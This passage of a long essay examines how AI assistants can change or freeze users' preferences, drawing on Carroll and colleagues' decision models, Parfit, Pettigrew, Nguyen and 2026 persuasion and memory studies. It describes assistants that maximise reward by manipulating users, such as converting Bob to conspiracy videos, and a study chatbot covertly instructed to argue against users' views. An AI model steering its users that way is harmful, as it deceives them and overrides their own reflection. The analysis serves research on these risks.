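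Carroll and colleagues also have a more general argument, since the failure of eight objectives does not prove that a ninth would fail. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other assistant to convert Bob. Because the numbers match, no objective that uses only the structure of the model can favor nudging Diana without also favoring converting Bob.

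A critic can reply that the model leaves out facts that distinguish the two cases, such as that the videos are false and that exercise is good for Diana. A designer could add those facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that this works for a single example, but doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact for an assistant that works across a person's whole life. Their argument therefore allows that the two cases have right answers, but shows that the designer needs a view about what makes influence acceptable before the calculation can give them.

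### Why a longer view makes influence pay

By the third step, converting Bob had produced a higher total score than leaving him unchanged. A lower score for the first video would only have delayed this. If he had scored it at −10,000, converting him would still have produced a higher total over 113 steps or more.

Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues' paper generalises the point for real-time reward. It applies when the person can be in one of two conditions, a particular action moves her from the original one to the other, and she cannot go back. Nothing happens by chance. Let $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ be the average score per step that some plan can earn in the long run once she has changed, and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ the best average the assistant can earn without changing her. If, for some positive $\epsilon$,

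$$\bar r_{\text{after}} - \bar r_{\text{without}} > \epsilon$$

then, over a long enough period, every best plan changes her. The proof rests on the fact that changing her has a limited cost, while the advantage keeps growing by more than $\epsilon$ per step on average. Eventually the advantage is larger. (Bob can change back, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is the same.)

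The theorem doesn't show that the influence is bad. A tutor who spends a dull month getting a child to enjoy reading also accepts lower reward at first for higher reward later. The problem is that an assistant maximising real-time reward would treat the tutor's method and Bob's videos alike if they scored the same.

Making an assistant plan less far ahead to discourage it from influencing users can encourage other kinds of influence. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead will show a reader a misleading headline she enjoys, even if she then loses trust in everything it recommends. A system that plans further ahead may not, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is advantageous only when the assistant plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead.

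Designers may not know how far ahead their system is planning. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, always picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its developer repeatedly retrains it on the results. Under favourable conditions, the recommender ends up making the same choices as it would if it planned the whole session. A short planning horizon would also defeat the purpose of Nadia's assistant, since she wants help with a year-long project.

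### The poet who hates poetry

If planning for a person's later satisfaction is dangerous, serving only her original preferences may seem safer. Carroll and colleagues test this idea with a case adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the case, a man named Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life and score every step of it at −10.

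An assistant using initial reward will push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because he wanted to be a poet when it started. This will also change his preferences, since only life as a poet makes him averse to poetry. An assistant can therefore cause changes of preference even if it ignores them. An assistant using real-time reward would leave Derek alone but convert Bob, whereas one using initial reward would leave Bob alone, provided that he has not yet seen a video when it starts.

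Carroll and colleagues label pushing Derek into poetry as undesirable, but they say such labels are their own judgement. Someone who values achievement over contentment could disagree, since Derek wanted to be a poet knowing it might make him unhappy. Keeping him in poetry for decades after he has come to hate it is harder to defend.

In Parfit's original case, a man had always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. Parfit asked whether the old desire still gave the man a reason to become one. Parfit also discussed two theories of what a person should do. According to the present-aim theory, she should act on her present aims and give no special weight to aims she will have later. Carroll and colleagues compare this with initial reward, at least if the assistant keeps updating its plans to fit her current aims. According to the self-interest theory, she should do what will be best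 for her in the long run, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. This theory is harder to turn into an objective because it doesn't settle whose standards determine what is best.

Parfit considered whether someone could avoid the problem by judging her life as a whole, from no particular time. He concluded that this is impossible in practice, because people always make their judgements at some time. An assistant faces the same limit, though it may seem better placed to take such a view, because every score available to it comes from the person at a particular time.

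### A rule that gives every version a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between versions of a person. It requires every version to think the assistant's plan at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

$\pi$ is the assistant's plan, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the plan of doing nothing, and $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score given by the person in condition $\theta$. Among the plans that pass, the assistant picks one that it could not improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Economists call this requirement Pareto efficiency, and the name combines that term with "unambiguous desirability".

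Bob's original self gives three steps of inaction a total of 30. A single video would reduce that total to −80, so he vetoes the video. Diana's numbers are the same, so her tired self vetoes the nudge and the trainer has to leave her on the couch. ParetoUD leads to inaction in four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues compare all eight objectives.

The rule is so cautious partly because it gives a veto to every version of the user that some action of the assistant could bring about, including versions the assistant has no intention of creating. Suppose enough flattery could turn Nadia into someone who despised teaching. That possible Nadia could then veto help with the lessons. A more persuasive assistant could change Nadia in more ways, so the rule may allow it to do less.

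The rule does permit action in some cases. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI assistant can persuade Taylor to do either. The versions of Taylor disagree about which career is better, but they all think staying stuck is worst, so the rule permits both plans and gives no reason to prefer either. It also doesn't restrict how the assistant persuades Taylor. If the assistant's maker earned a commission from cookery schools, the assistant could push Taylor towards cooking without breaking the rule.

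Carroll and colleagues say the requirement generalises a test for nudges, which are attempts to influence a choice without forbidding any option. Under an earlier test, a nudge was acceptable if people approved of it afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Under his alternative, they must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. That would protect Bob, but it would also rule out a nudge that Diana might be glad of for years.

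### Weighing past, present and future selves

A person deciding for herself cannot give every version of her a veto, because doing nothing is also a choice that some of them will dislike. Pettigrew spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that becoming a parent would change what he valued. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people treat themselves as a group made up of their past, present and future selves, and choose on behalf of the group. The value of an option $a$ in a given future is then a weighted average:

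$$U(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

$U_i(a)$ is how much the self at time $i$ values the outcome, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. If the person doesn't know which future will follow, she averages over the possibilities using her present beliefs. If she has learned sensibly, these already take account of the evidence behind her past beliefs, so she doesn't need to average those in too. This reasoning doesn't extend to her old values, because her present values may simply have replaced them.

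Suppose Nadia's selves score her two options as shown below. The last self is the person she would become if she chose the option in that row, so it differs between rows.

| | Nadia in January | Nadia in June | Nadia next year | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the lease | 10 | 4 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Take up teaching | 2 | 7 | 9 | 6.0 |

If all three versions of Nadia get equal weight, she should sign the lease. If January's Nadia gets no weight and the other two share it equally, the lease averages 6 and teaching averages 8. The lease scores higher only if January's Nadia gets more than a fifth of the weight, so the choice depends on how much a past self should count.

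The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that past selves should not count at all, and that it would be strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and studied hard so that she could support herself. Then she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. She can do so only because her earlier selves made sacrifices for a different purpose. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and has since died. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give some weight to her grandmother's hope that she would go to university.

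But Blandine changed her mind, unlike Roshni's grandmother. Pettigrew answers that the selves who loved music never changed their minds either, because each was gone before the change came. That will convince only someone who already thinks of a person as a group. On a more ordinary view, Blandine made the sacrifices herself and may decide that they no longer bind her. Even if Pettigrew is right, he has shown at this point only that she may give her past some weight, not that she must, and it doesn't follow that an assistant may do so on her behalf. If Nadia chooses teaching and her assistant keeps arguing for the lease because of what she wanted in January, it is overruling her with a wish she has given up.

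Future selves have a stronger claim because they have to live with what the present self decides. Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) that people should therefore give their future selves' preferences some weight, though they may be allowed to give their present ones a little more. But future selves can want things that the present self opposes. Pettigrew's character Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that after he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew compares this with Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who arranges to give away his land because he fears losing his youthful ideals. If Fernando's later self gets enough weight, Fernando should not bind himself, even though the purpose of binding himself is to stop that later self from deciding.

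Pettigrew accepts that his argument doesn't fix the exact weights. The freedom this leaves may be good when a person is choosing for herself. It is more troubling in an assistant, because whoever sets the weights can decide between the restaurant and the lessons while appearing only to calculate.

The scores also need a common scale. Halving both of January's scores doesn't change her preferences, but with equal weights the two options now tie at a total of 17 each. Carroll and colleagues add that a person's selves have a reason to exaggerate if they supply their own scores. The original Bob could raise his penalty for videos until the assistant left him alone, the converted Bob could then raise his reward for them, and so on indefinitely.

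The answer can also depend on how finely someone describes the options. Pettigrew gives the example of deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If adoption is described only as becoming her parent, each of his selves values it at 2 and not adopting at 1. He then divides adoption into two cases, one where Sophie is an introvert and one where she is an extrovert. His later selves come to prefer whichever they think she is, but they are sometimes wrong. Once the calculation includes what those mistaken selves would think of the real Sophie, the average value of adoption falls to 0, so he should not adopt.

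Pettigrew's solution is to describe the options in enough detail to include everything that any of a person's selves will ever care about. This is consistent but hard to carry out. In January, Nadia could not have listed what a teacher would come to care about, such as whether a nervous pupil comes back the next week.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory is a significant advance, but they doubt that a person's weights are separate from her present values. The original Bob's dislike of the videos may already reflect how little he thinks a contented conspiracy theorist's opinion should count. They also warn that someone who resets her weights at every decision may keep abandoning her plans.

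The theory needs further limits before an assistant can use it, because the assistant can change the selves whose scores it averages. Suppose the assistant leaves out January's Nadia but can make next year's restaurant owner so devoted to the restaurant that she scores the lease at 13. The lease then averages 8.5, higher than teaching's 8. Fixing the weights would not prevent this, because the assistant changed a score.

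### Whether a pragmatist should accept the question

Dewey would probably object to this whole approach. A DR-MDP assumes that each version of Nadia can already score every outcome, and the designer only has to decide which version to satisfy. But Nadia has not yet appraised teaching as a living, so she doesn't have the settled view of it that the model assumes.

The model also shows that a person changed, but not whether she had a good reason. Bob might come to want the videos because he has examined the evidence, or because he has watched them until nothing else seems interesting. If the probabilities and scores are the same, the model represents both as the same change from one $\theta$ to another. For a pragmatist, whether Bob inquired or was worn down matters more than whether his earlier or later preferences are satisfied.

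Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which lets a person score what the assistant does but not directly score a change in her own preferences. Pettigrew's character Giang is serious about everything and still prefers to be, but he would like to care a little more about fun. He thinks spending time with his friend Gail would help him do so. An assistant that had only Giang's current scores would keep recommending serious films, even though he wants help to change.

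A defender of the model can reply that an assistant has to act, whatever theory of value its designer holds. By Friday, Nadia's assistant will either have paid the deposit or not. Designers can also write an objective that depends on the whole history of events, and so rewards changes that come through honest inquiry. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective of this kind can be converted into an ordinary decision problem with the same best plans by including the history in the problem's description of the world. A pragmatist's standard could therefore take the same mathematical form as the others.

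This reply is correct, but accepting it means accepting most of the pragmatist's position. If the objective depends on how someone came to change, the designer needs an account of which ways of changing are good and which are bad, and the mathematics doesn't provide one. A pragmatist can still use the model to check whether a proposed assistant would gain by changing its user. She has good reason to check, because an assistant that rewarded every change in a user's goals as a sign of growth would also have an incentive to unsettle the user. But she need not accept that the assistant's purpose is to satisfy one of the user's selves, or an average of them.

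### What later work has made of the result

People often help friends whose values are changing, and do so acceptably, without a theory of whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues hope that AI assistants can do the same. In their account, designers face a trade-off between helping only where the benefit is unambiguous, which may mean doing very little, and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

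*Constructive Alignment* takes up the second option. It interprets the DR-MDP results as showing that alignment has no definite target until someone specifies which of a person's changing preferences count. It traces manipulation, freezing and excessive caution to that choice, rather than treating them as separate faults. It proposes that designers also try to control how preferences change, within constraints on how an assistant may influence them. This is a reasonable response to Bob and Diana, whose cases have the same numbers but involve different kinds of influence, though someone still has to use judgement to choose the constraints.

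*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Pettigrew's theory as part of the case against holding people to their present values, but its own model simulates a population of users and assistants that influence one another while social conditions change. It scores each user's values by how closely they match the values that would work best in those conditions. The score doesn't average the values of a person's past, present and future selves or depend on the judgment of any of them, so the disagreement between Bob's two conditions doesn't arise.

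If Nadia moved to a town where everyone admired business owners and looked down on teachers, a preference for the restaurant might score better on the paper's measure, whatever she thought of it in any year of her life. The paper says that its scores are not ethical verdicts, and that resisting society may sometimes be a moral necessity. The scores can help researchers study whether a population adapts to new conditions, but an assistant couldn't use them to decide whether to pay Nadia's deposit.

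## How an assistant can keep a user's values from changing

An assistant that serves only a user's initial preferences may keep them from changing because its objective rewards it for doing so. An assistant without that objective can have the same effect through how it interprets the user's choices, what it stores about her, when it asks her to name a goal, and which tasks it takes over.

An assistant can have an outdated view of a user's values without keeping them from changing. If Nadia already cares more about teaching and her assistant still thinks she wants a restaurant, the assistant is just wrong about her. It keeps her values from changing only through its actions, for example by filling her Saturdays with supplier visits before the lessons have come to matter to her. Researchers have tested for outdated views much more than for actions that prevent change.

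### Inference that assumes stable wants

Suppose Nadia's aim is either the restaurant (A) or teaching (B), and each week she picks the activity that suits her aim four times out of five. Each choice then favours one aim over the other by 4 to 1. An assistant that starts undecided and rules out any change of aim multiplies these odds together. After five choices for the restaurant, the odds in favour of A are

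$$4^5 = 1024 \text{ to } 1$$

Each choice for teaching divides the odds by 4, so Nadia has to choose teaching five times to bring the assistant back to even odds. After twenty weeks of choosing the restaurant, she would have to choose teaching twenty times, so such an assistant takes longer to notice that she has changed if it has known her longer.

Another assistant allows a 10% chance that her aim has switched since her last choice. If $b$ is the probability it gives to teaching, it adjusts $b$ before each new choice:

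$$b' = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1 - b)$$

It then updates $b'$ on what she chooses, using the same 4 to 1 odds. Because it never becomes certain, it can change its estimate quickly.

| Nadia's choices so far | Probability of teaching if change is ruled out | Probability of teaching if change is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Five for the restaurant | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Then one for teaching | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| Then two for teaching | 0.015 | 0.73 |
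| Then five for teaching | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Reacting this quickly leads to mistakes. If Nadia never stopped wanting the restaurant, she would still choose teaching a fifth of the time, and over fifty weeks she would choose it two weeks in a row about twice. Each time, the flexible assistant would wrongly conclude that her aim had probably changed. A 10% chance of change every week also implies about five changes of aim a year, which is too many for most careers.

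An assistant that rules out changes in a user's values can delay its own correction. Suppose it assumes that a user still wants to run a restaurant, and it books supplier visits on Saturdays when she might have taught. She then has fewer chances to make the choices that would correct it, so its mistake starts to keep her from changing.

### Whether current models notice a change

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, measured how people's preferences changed after new experiences. They asked 160 people to name a new experience they had planned and rate six preferences it might affect, then to rate the same preferences about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences analysed, between two and five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be survey noise. Even so, an assistant that assumed preferences never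 change would be wrong fairly often over a year.

The researchers used these results to generate six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user, for example, likes the assistant to answer with Socratic questions. She then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice, but mentions only the new job. Later, a model has to choose which of five replies suits her best, and one of them fits her old preference.

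The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Every model picked the outdated reply more often than it would have if its errors had been spread evenly, but that reply made up only 29% of wrong answers on average, against an expected 25%. The models were also only about three percentage points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Most of their difficulty therefore had causes other than a bias toward old preferences. Part of it came from the test's design, since the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

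A smaller test of two newer models isolates the problem better. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 200 questions about changed preferences, along with only the conversations that mattered. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full six months, so they weren't failing because the evidence was hard to find. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. People could usually make the inference without that sentence: in a check of 60 questions, most of the three readers picked the intended new preference 52 times. (A real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic questions, of course.)

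Nadia could therefore help her assistant a lot by telling it that she has changed, but she may not have put the change into words yet. Her questions can also mislead it. *STALE* (2026), a test built on 400 scenarios, found that models could recognise that a memory was out of date and still fail to act on the update. Questions that assumed the old information was still true were especially likely to mislead them. If Nadia asks out of habit which supplier to call first, her question implies that she still wants the restaurant.

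### Memory that shapes what the user sees next

Assistants record much of what they remember without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. It identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so it may have missed a few.

An assistant can also broaden a preference when it records it. According to *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), memory systems frequently drop the context of a preference and store it as a general instruction. Suppose Nadia says in March that she wants to keep things cheap until she has saved the deposit, and her assistant stores "prefers cheap options". When she looks for a teacher training course in June, the assistant shows her only the cheapest ones, and she decides teacher training isn't very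 good.

How often an assistant relies on a user's old preferences depends on the kind of memory it has. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with two kinds of memory, using simulated users whose histories came from real social media activity. With a written profile that it kept revising, the model relied on an expired preference in 26% of the relevant tests. With a system that stored separate facts and retrieved those closest to the question, the figure was 51%. In typical failures, the model built an answer around a cruise the user was no longer planning or a craft she had given up. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a similar difference for one simulated user who stopped eating spicy food and pork. A revised summary crossed both out, while a retrieval system was more likely to bury current preferences under old records.

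These tests show that assistants act on old preferences, but a user's values freeze only if she also sees less of what might change them. *MemBubble* (2026) gives the example of a user who complained about immigration and later asks for local news. An assistant that selects stories to fit the complaint gives her fewer reasons to think about anything else. Memory can also affect advice. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that adding stored details about a user changed how models reasoned about open-ended requests for guidance, by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations depending on the model.

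Evidence from real users is more mixed. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a live experiment in which a language model wrote a profile of each user's interests for a recommender system. The system showed items meant to explore new interests 41% less often than items matching known ones, but people shown the exploratory items were 14% more likely to watch them. The system may have let through only the strongest exploratory items, which would make them look more popular than they were. But the profiles also revived old interests that the existing system had neglected because it focused on recent behaviour, so a long memory can widen what someone sees. Because the experiment measured viewing, we can't tell from it whether what the system left out kept any viewer's values from changing.

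### Naming a goal too early

Before an assistant can track a goal, someone has to put the goal into words. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) gives an example of what can go wrong next. A relative of his went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily totals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps were more important than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

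Value capture begins when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simpler version of them in her surroundings, often a number. She lets it dominate her reasoning without adapting it to herself. Nguyen contrasts this with using a number as a proxy. Someone who uses her step count as a proxy for health checks every few months whether she feels better, and drops the target if she doesn't.

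In January, Nadia's assistant might have asked what success would look like and turned her answer into a chart of how much of the deposit she had saved. It can read her bank balance, but it can't measure the pleasure of watching a neighbour make a decent sauce for the first time. On the chart, the money she spends on ingredients for each Saturday appears as a small setback. Nadia may still say that she loves cooking with people while judging each week by the chart. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because the number changes how she applies her values but not how she describes them.

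The restaurant fits Nguyen's definition of value capture less well than the chart does, because it was Nadia's own idea and value capture concerns values that come from outside. But naming a goal can also commit someone to it. Once Nadia's assistant has made a year of plans for the restaurant, changing her mind means explaining herself and undoing the work, which may be enough to make her put off reconsidering.

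Nguyen's best evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to compare schools with quite different missions, which often made them ask what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most applicants in online discussions seemed to assume that they should go to the highest-ranked school they could. Some were being practical, since employers cared about the rankings too, but Espeland and Sauder thought that most had come to care about the rankings for their own sake. The study observed the effect of a public ranking, and an assistant's chart might have a weaker effect. Nguyen mainly objects that institutions need standard measures, which suit nobody in particular. An assistant could design a measure for Nadia alone, though it would still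 tend to choose something it could count.

### Delegating the experience that would have changed her

Today, someone leaving for a meeting may check her calendar, search her email for the address and look up the route. An assistant could replace all this by telling her when to leave. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) accept that this would spare her distractions. But they hold that a self forms through its interactions with people, places and tools, and that an assistant that anticipates her actions removes some of those interactions.

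The argument is stronger for activities that teach people whether they like what they are pursuing than for tasks like searching email, which people can probably skip without losing a chance to revise their values. Nguyen relies on Millgram's view that people test a value by living under it. His example is rock climbing, where he could discover which aim suited him only by climbing himself. He first adopted the usual aim of completing harder and harder climbs, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and he flourished.

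In January, Nadia's assistant could have tested her menu without her by surveying two hundred local people and hiring a caterer to cook samples. That would have produced better data than a few neighbours on a Saturday, but no neighbour would have asked her how she made anything, and she would probably still want a restaurant. Schiller and colleagues cite a definition on which an assistant meets its user's expectations by choosing actions that avoid surprising her, but the lessons began with a question Nadia didn't expect.

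Delegation can also help a user's values change. Because the assistant works out what the dishes cost and watches for leases, Nadia has more free time to spend with her neighbours. Handing over the spreadsheets might help her outgrow her January goal, whereas handing over the cooking would protect it. The case made here rests on argument and on examples like Nguyen's, and Schiller and colleagues leave open how such assistants will affect their users.

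### A simulation of assistants anchored to the past

The July 2026 simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* follows 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. Each user's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions. At every step she moves slightly at random, towards her neighbours' values, towards the values that best fit current social conditions, and towards her assistant's model of her. That model, $M$, follows her actual values, $V$, with a delay:

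$$M_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda) M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ sets how quickly the assistant updates. The assistant then pulls the user towards its model of her:

$$\Delta V_{\text{AI}} = \alpha\,(M_t - V_t)$$

The researchers call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user back towards her past, not how well it serves her. When $\alpha$ is zero, the assistant has no effect on what she values.

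They also work out what happens to a single pair when social conditions change at a steady speed, leaving out neighbours and random movement. The user never quite catches up. Dividing the distance by which she trails by the speed of change gives her delay in steps:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $w$ is how quickly she learns from the conditions around her. With the simulation's standard value of 0.05, the delays are as follows.

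| Pull towards the past ($\alpha$) | Assistant's learning rate ($\lambda$) | User's delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

A strong pull does little harm if the assistant updates quickly, because it then pulls her towards who she was only recently. The full simulation showed a similar pattern after sudden changes in social conditions. Recovery took much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1, and faster updating shortened it. The researchers warn that very fast updating might make a real system swing back and forth, as the flexible assistant did in response to Nadia's stray Saturdays.

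The user may also be unable to notice that her assistant is holding her back. In the steady case, the gap between her values and the assistant's model of them depends on the speed of change and on $\lambda$, but not on $\alpha$, so an assistant that holds her back severely seems to understand her as well as one that barely affects her. After an extreme shock, simulated users with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them. The paper calls this a "trust trap".

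The equations assume that assistants pull people towards their past, so the simulation is not evidence that real assistants do. It shows how large the effect would be under that assumption, and which settings would reduce it. Although the paper is about society, the same equations would describe Nadia if the social conditions stood for whatever she was learning on her Saturdays.

In an extended version, social conditions depend partly on what people value. Assistants that hold back changes in individuals' values then also slow change across society, which gives each person less reason to change their values.

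### Lock-in across many users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose another way a population could get stuck. A language model learns from what people believe and repeats it to them. They take the repetition as independent support, so they count their own opinions more than once and become more confident. The model then learns from their increased confidence.

Their mathematical model has $N - 1$ people and one AI system, all estimating some unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving new evidence, so they ought to reach the truth eventually. They fail to, with probability 1, if

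$$(N-1)\,\tau_{\text{AI}}\,\tau_{\text{H}} > 1$$

where $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ is the weight the AI gives each person's view and $\tau_{\text{H}}$ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With only Nadia and her assistant, at least one of them would have to trust the other more than itself. The result also assumes that there is a true answer to find, which is doubtful when the question is whether to teach or run a restaurant.

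Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had read everyone's opinions. On each of four contested topics, their views converged near one extreme. The same model also played the authority, and the simulated people had instructions about how far to trust it, so real people might well have converged less.

The researchers also analysed a year of real conversations from 167,062 users of a site that gave access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what people wrote. On their main measure, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When they tracked the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards a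 loss of variety after updates, but only two did so clearly. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may have been using the new versions for different tasks, and the concepts in someone's messages are only a rough guide to what that person values.

Even if the hypothesis is right, an assistant in the loop it describes would first change its user's values and only later keep them from changing. People who start out with different views have to change before they can agree, and some of the simulated people reversed their opinions completely.

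### When resisting change is the point

Some things are valuable because they resist change. Nadia's promise to teach her neighbour's son would be worth little if it ended whenever she lost interest. An assistant that updated her goals after two unusual Saturdays would be bad at helping people keep their promises.

People also ask for help resisting their own later wishes, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Nguyen accepts that many people buy Fitbits because they expect the score to keep them walking when their willpower fails. He regards value capture as a trade-off in which they gain motivation but give up some control over the details of what they value. That may be worthwhile for someone who has failed to exercise for ten years.

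It is also often better to guess that a user's interests will last than that they will change. Of the 1,554 sustained interests that Jiang and colleagues examined in social media data over 30 days, 77% kept recurring, 13% faded and 8% were emerging. The July 2026 simulation paper adds that people anchored to older values might be better protected against, for example, an erosion of human rights.

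A commitment can usually restrict what a person does without limiting what she finds out. Nadia could honour a year's lease and discover during it that she would rather teach. An assistant that reminds her to pay the rent helps her keep her commitment, but if it also stops mentioning the lessons because her profile lists "restaurant", it helps keep her values from changing.

The two are harder to separate when the user has asked the assistant to protect the value itself. Suppose Nadia had said in January that she always loses heart halfway through a project, and that the assistant must not let her talk herself out of the restaurant. Her instruction clearly covers a dull week of meetings about extractor fans. But she gave it before she had taught anyone, so she can't have considered whether it should cover what happened in June. If the assistant applies it anyway, it may keep her values from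 changing by doing what she asked. But it may also fail her at the moment she was worried about if it decides that the instruction no longer applies.

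## How an assistant can change what a user values

An assistant can also change a user's values in ways they would not otherwise have changed. This is steering if the direction of the change comes from the assistant, its training or its maker rather than from the user's own reflection. Steering can happen without anyone intending it, for example if the assistant learned in training to give whatever answers users approve of, if it habitually stresses some considerations over others, or if the user relies on it so heavily that she adopts its judgements as her own.

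A change is evidence of steering only if it is in someone's values, not just her opinions. Suppose Nadia's assistant persuades her that most new restaurants close within three years. This new opinion may lead her to prefer the college's teaching job to the lease. But she may care about independence as much as before and just think a restaurant is a worse way to get it. Her values have changed if independence also stops counting as a reason in other choices, such as whether to accept a loan from her parents. Most experiments on AI influence measure what people think about one political issue or one quarrel, and very few test whether people have come to want something different from their lives.

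### Experiments on persuasion

The largest effects come from open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. Ordinary members of the public raised it by about 5 points, professional canvassers by 7 and elite debaters by 8, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

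The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

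In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. So the model could change what people did, at least with a small sum. But when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either conversation. The effect on policy opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

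Few people outside an experiment would argue about policy with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot they had built for four weeks, then randomly switched some of them to a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. It moved a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is small enough to be chance. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and the vote by 21 points.

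The covert arguments had so little effect partly because users rarely saw them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, since users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments, and their views changed no more than other users' did. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

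Timing probably widened the gap too. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, when some of the covert arguments were weeks old. The covert effect looked larger among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last day, although the researchers warn that this comparison doesn't establish a cause. If the effect of the open conversation faded as it did in Hackenburg's experiments, it would be far smaller than 21 points by the following summer.

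These results are reassuring about a company that wants to change its users' politics in secret. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. I'm less reassured about Nadia, who talks to her assistant about the restaurant every week, so it doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. A smaller test in the same study is closer to her situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Nadia does have the advantage of first-hand evidence about her Saturdays, while most people have none about basic income.

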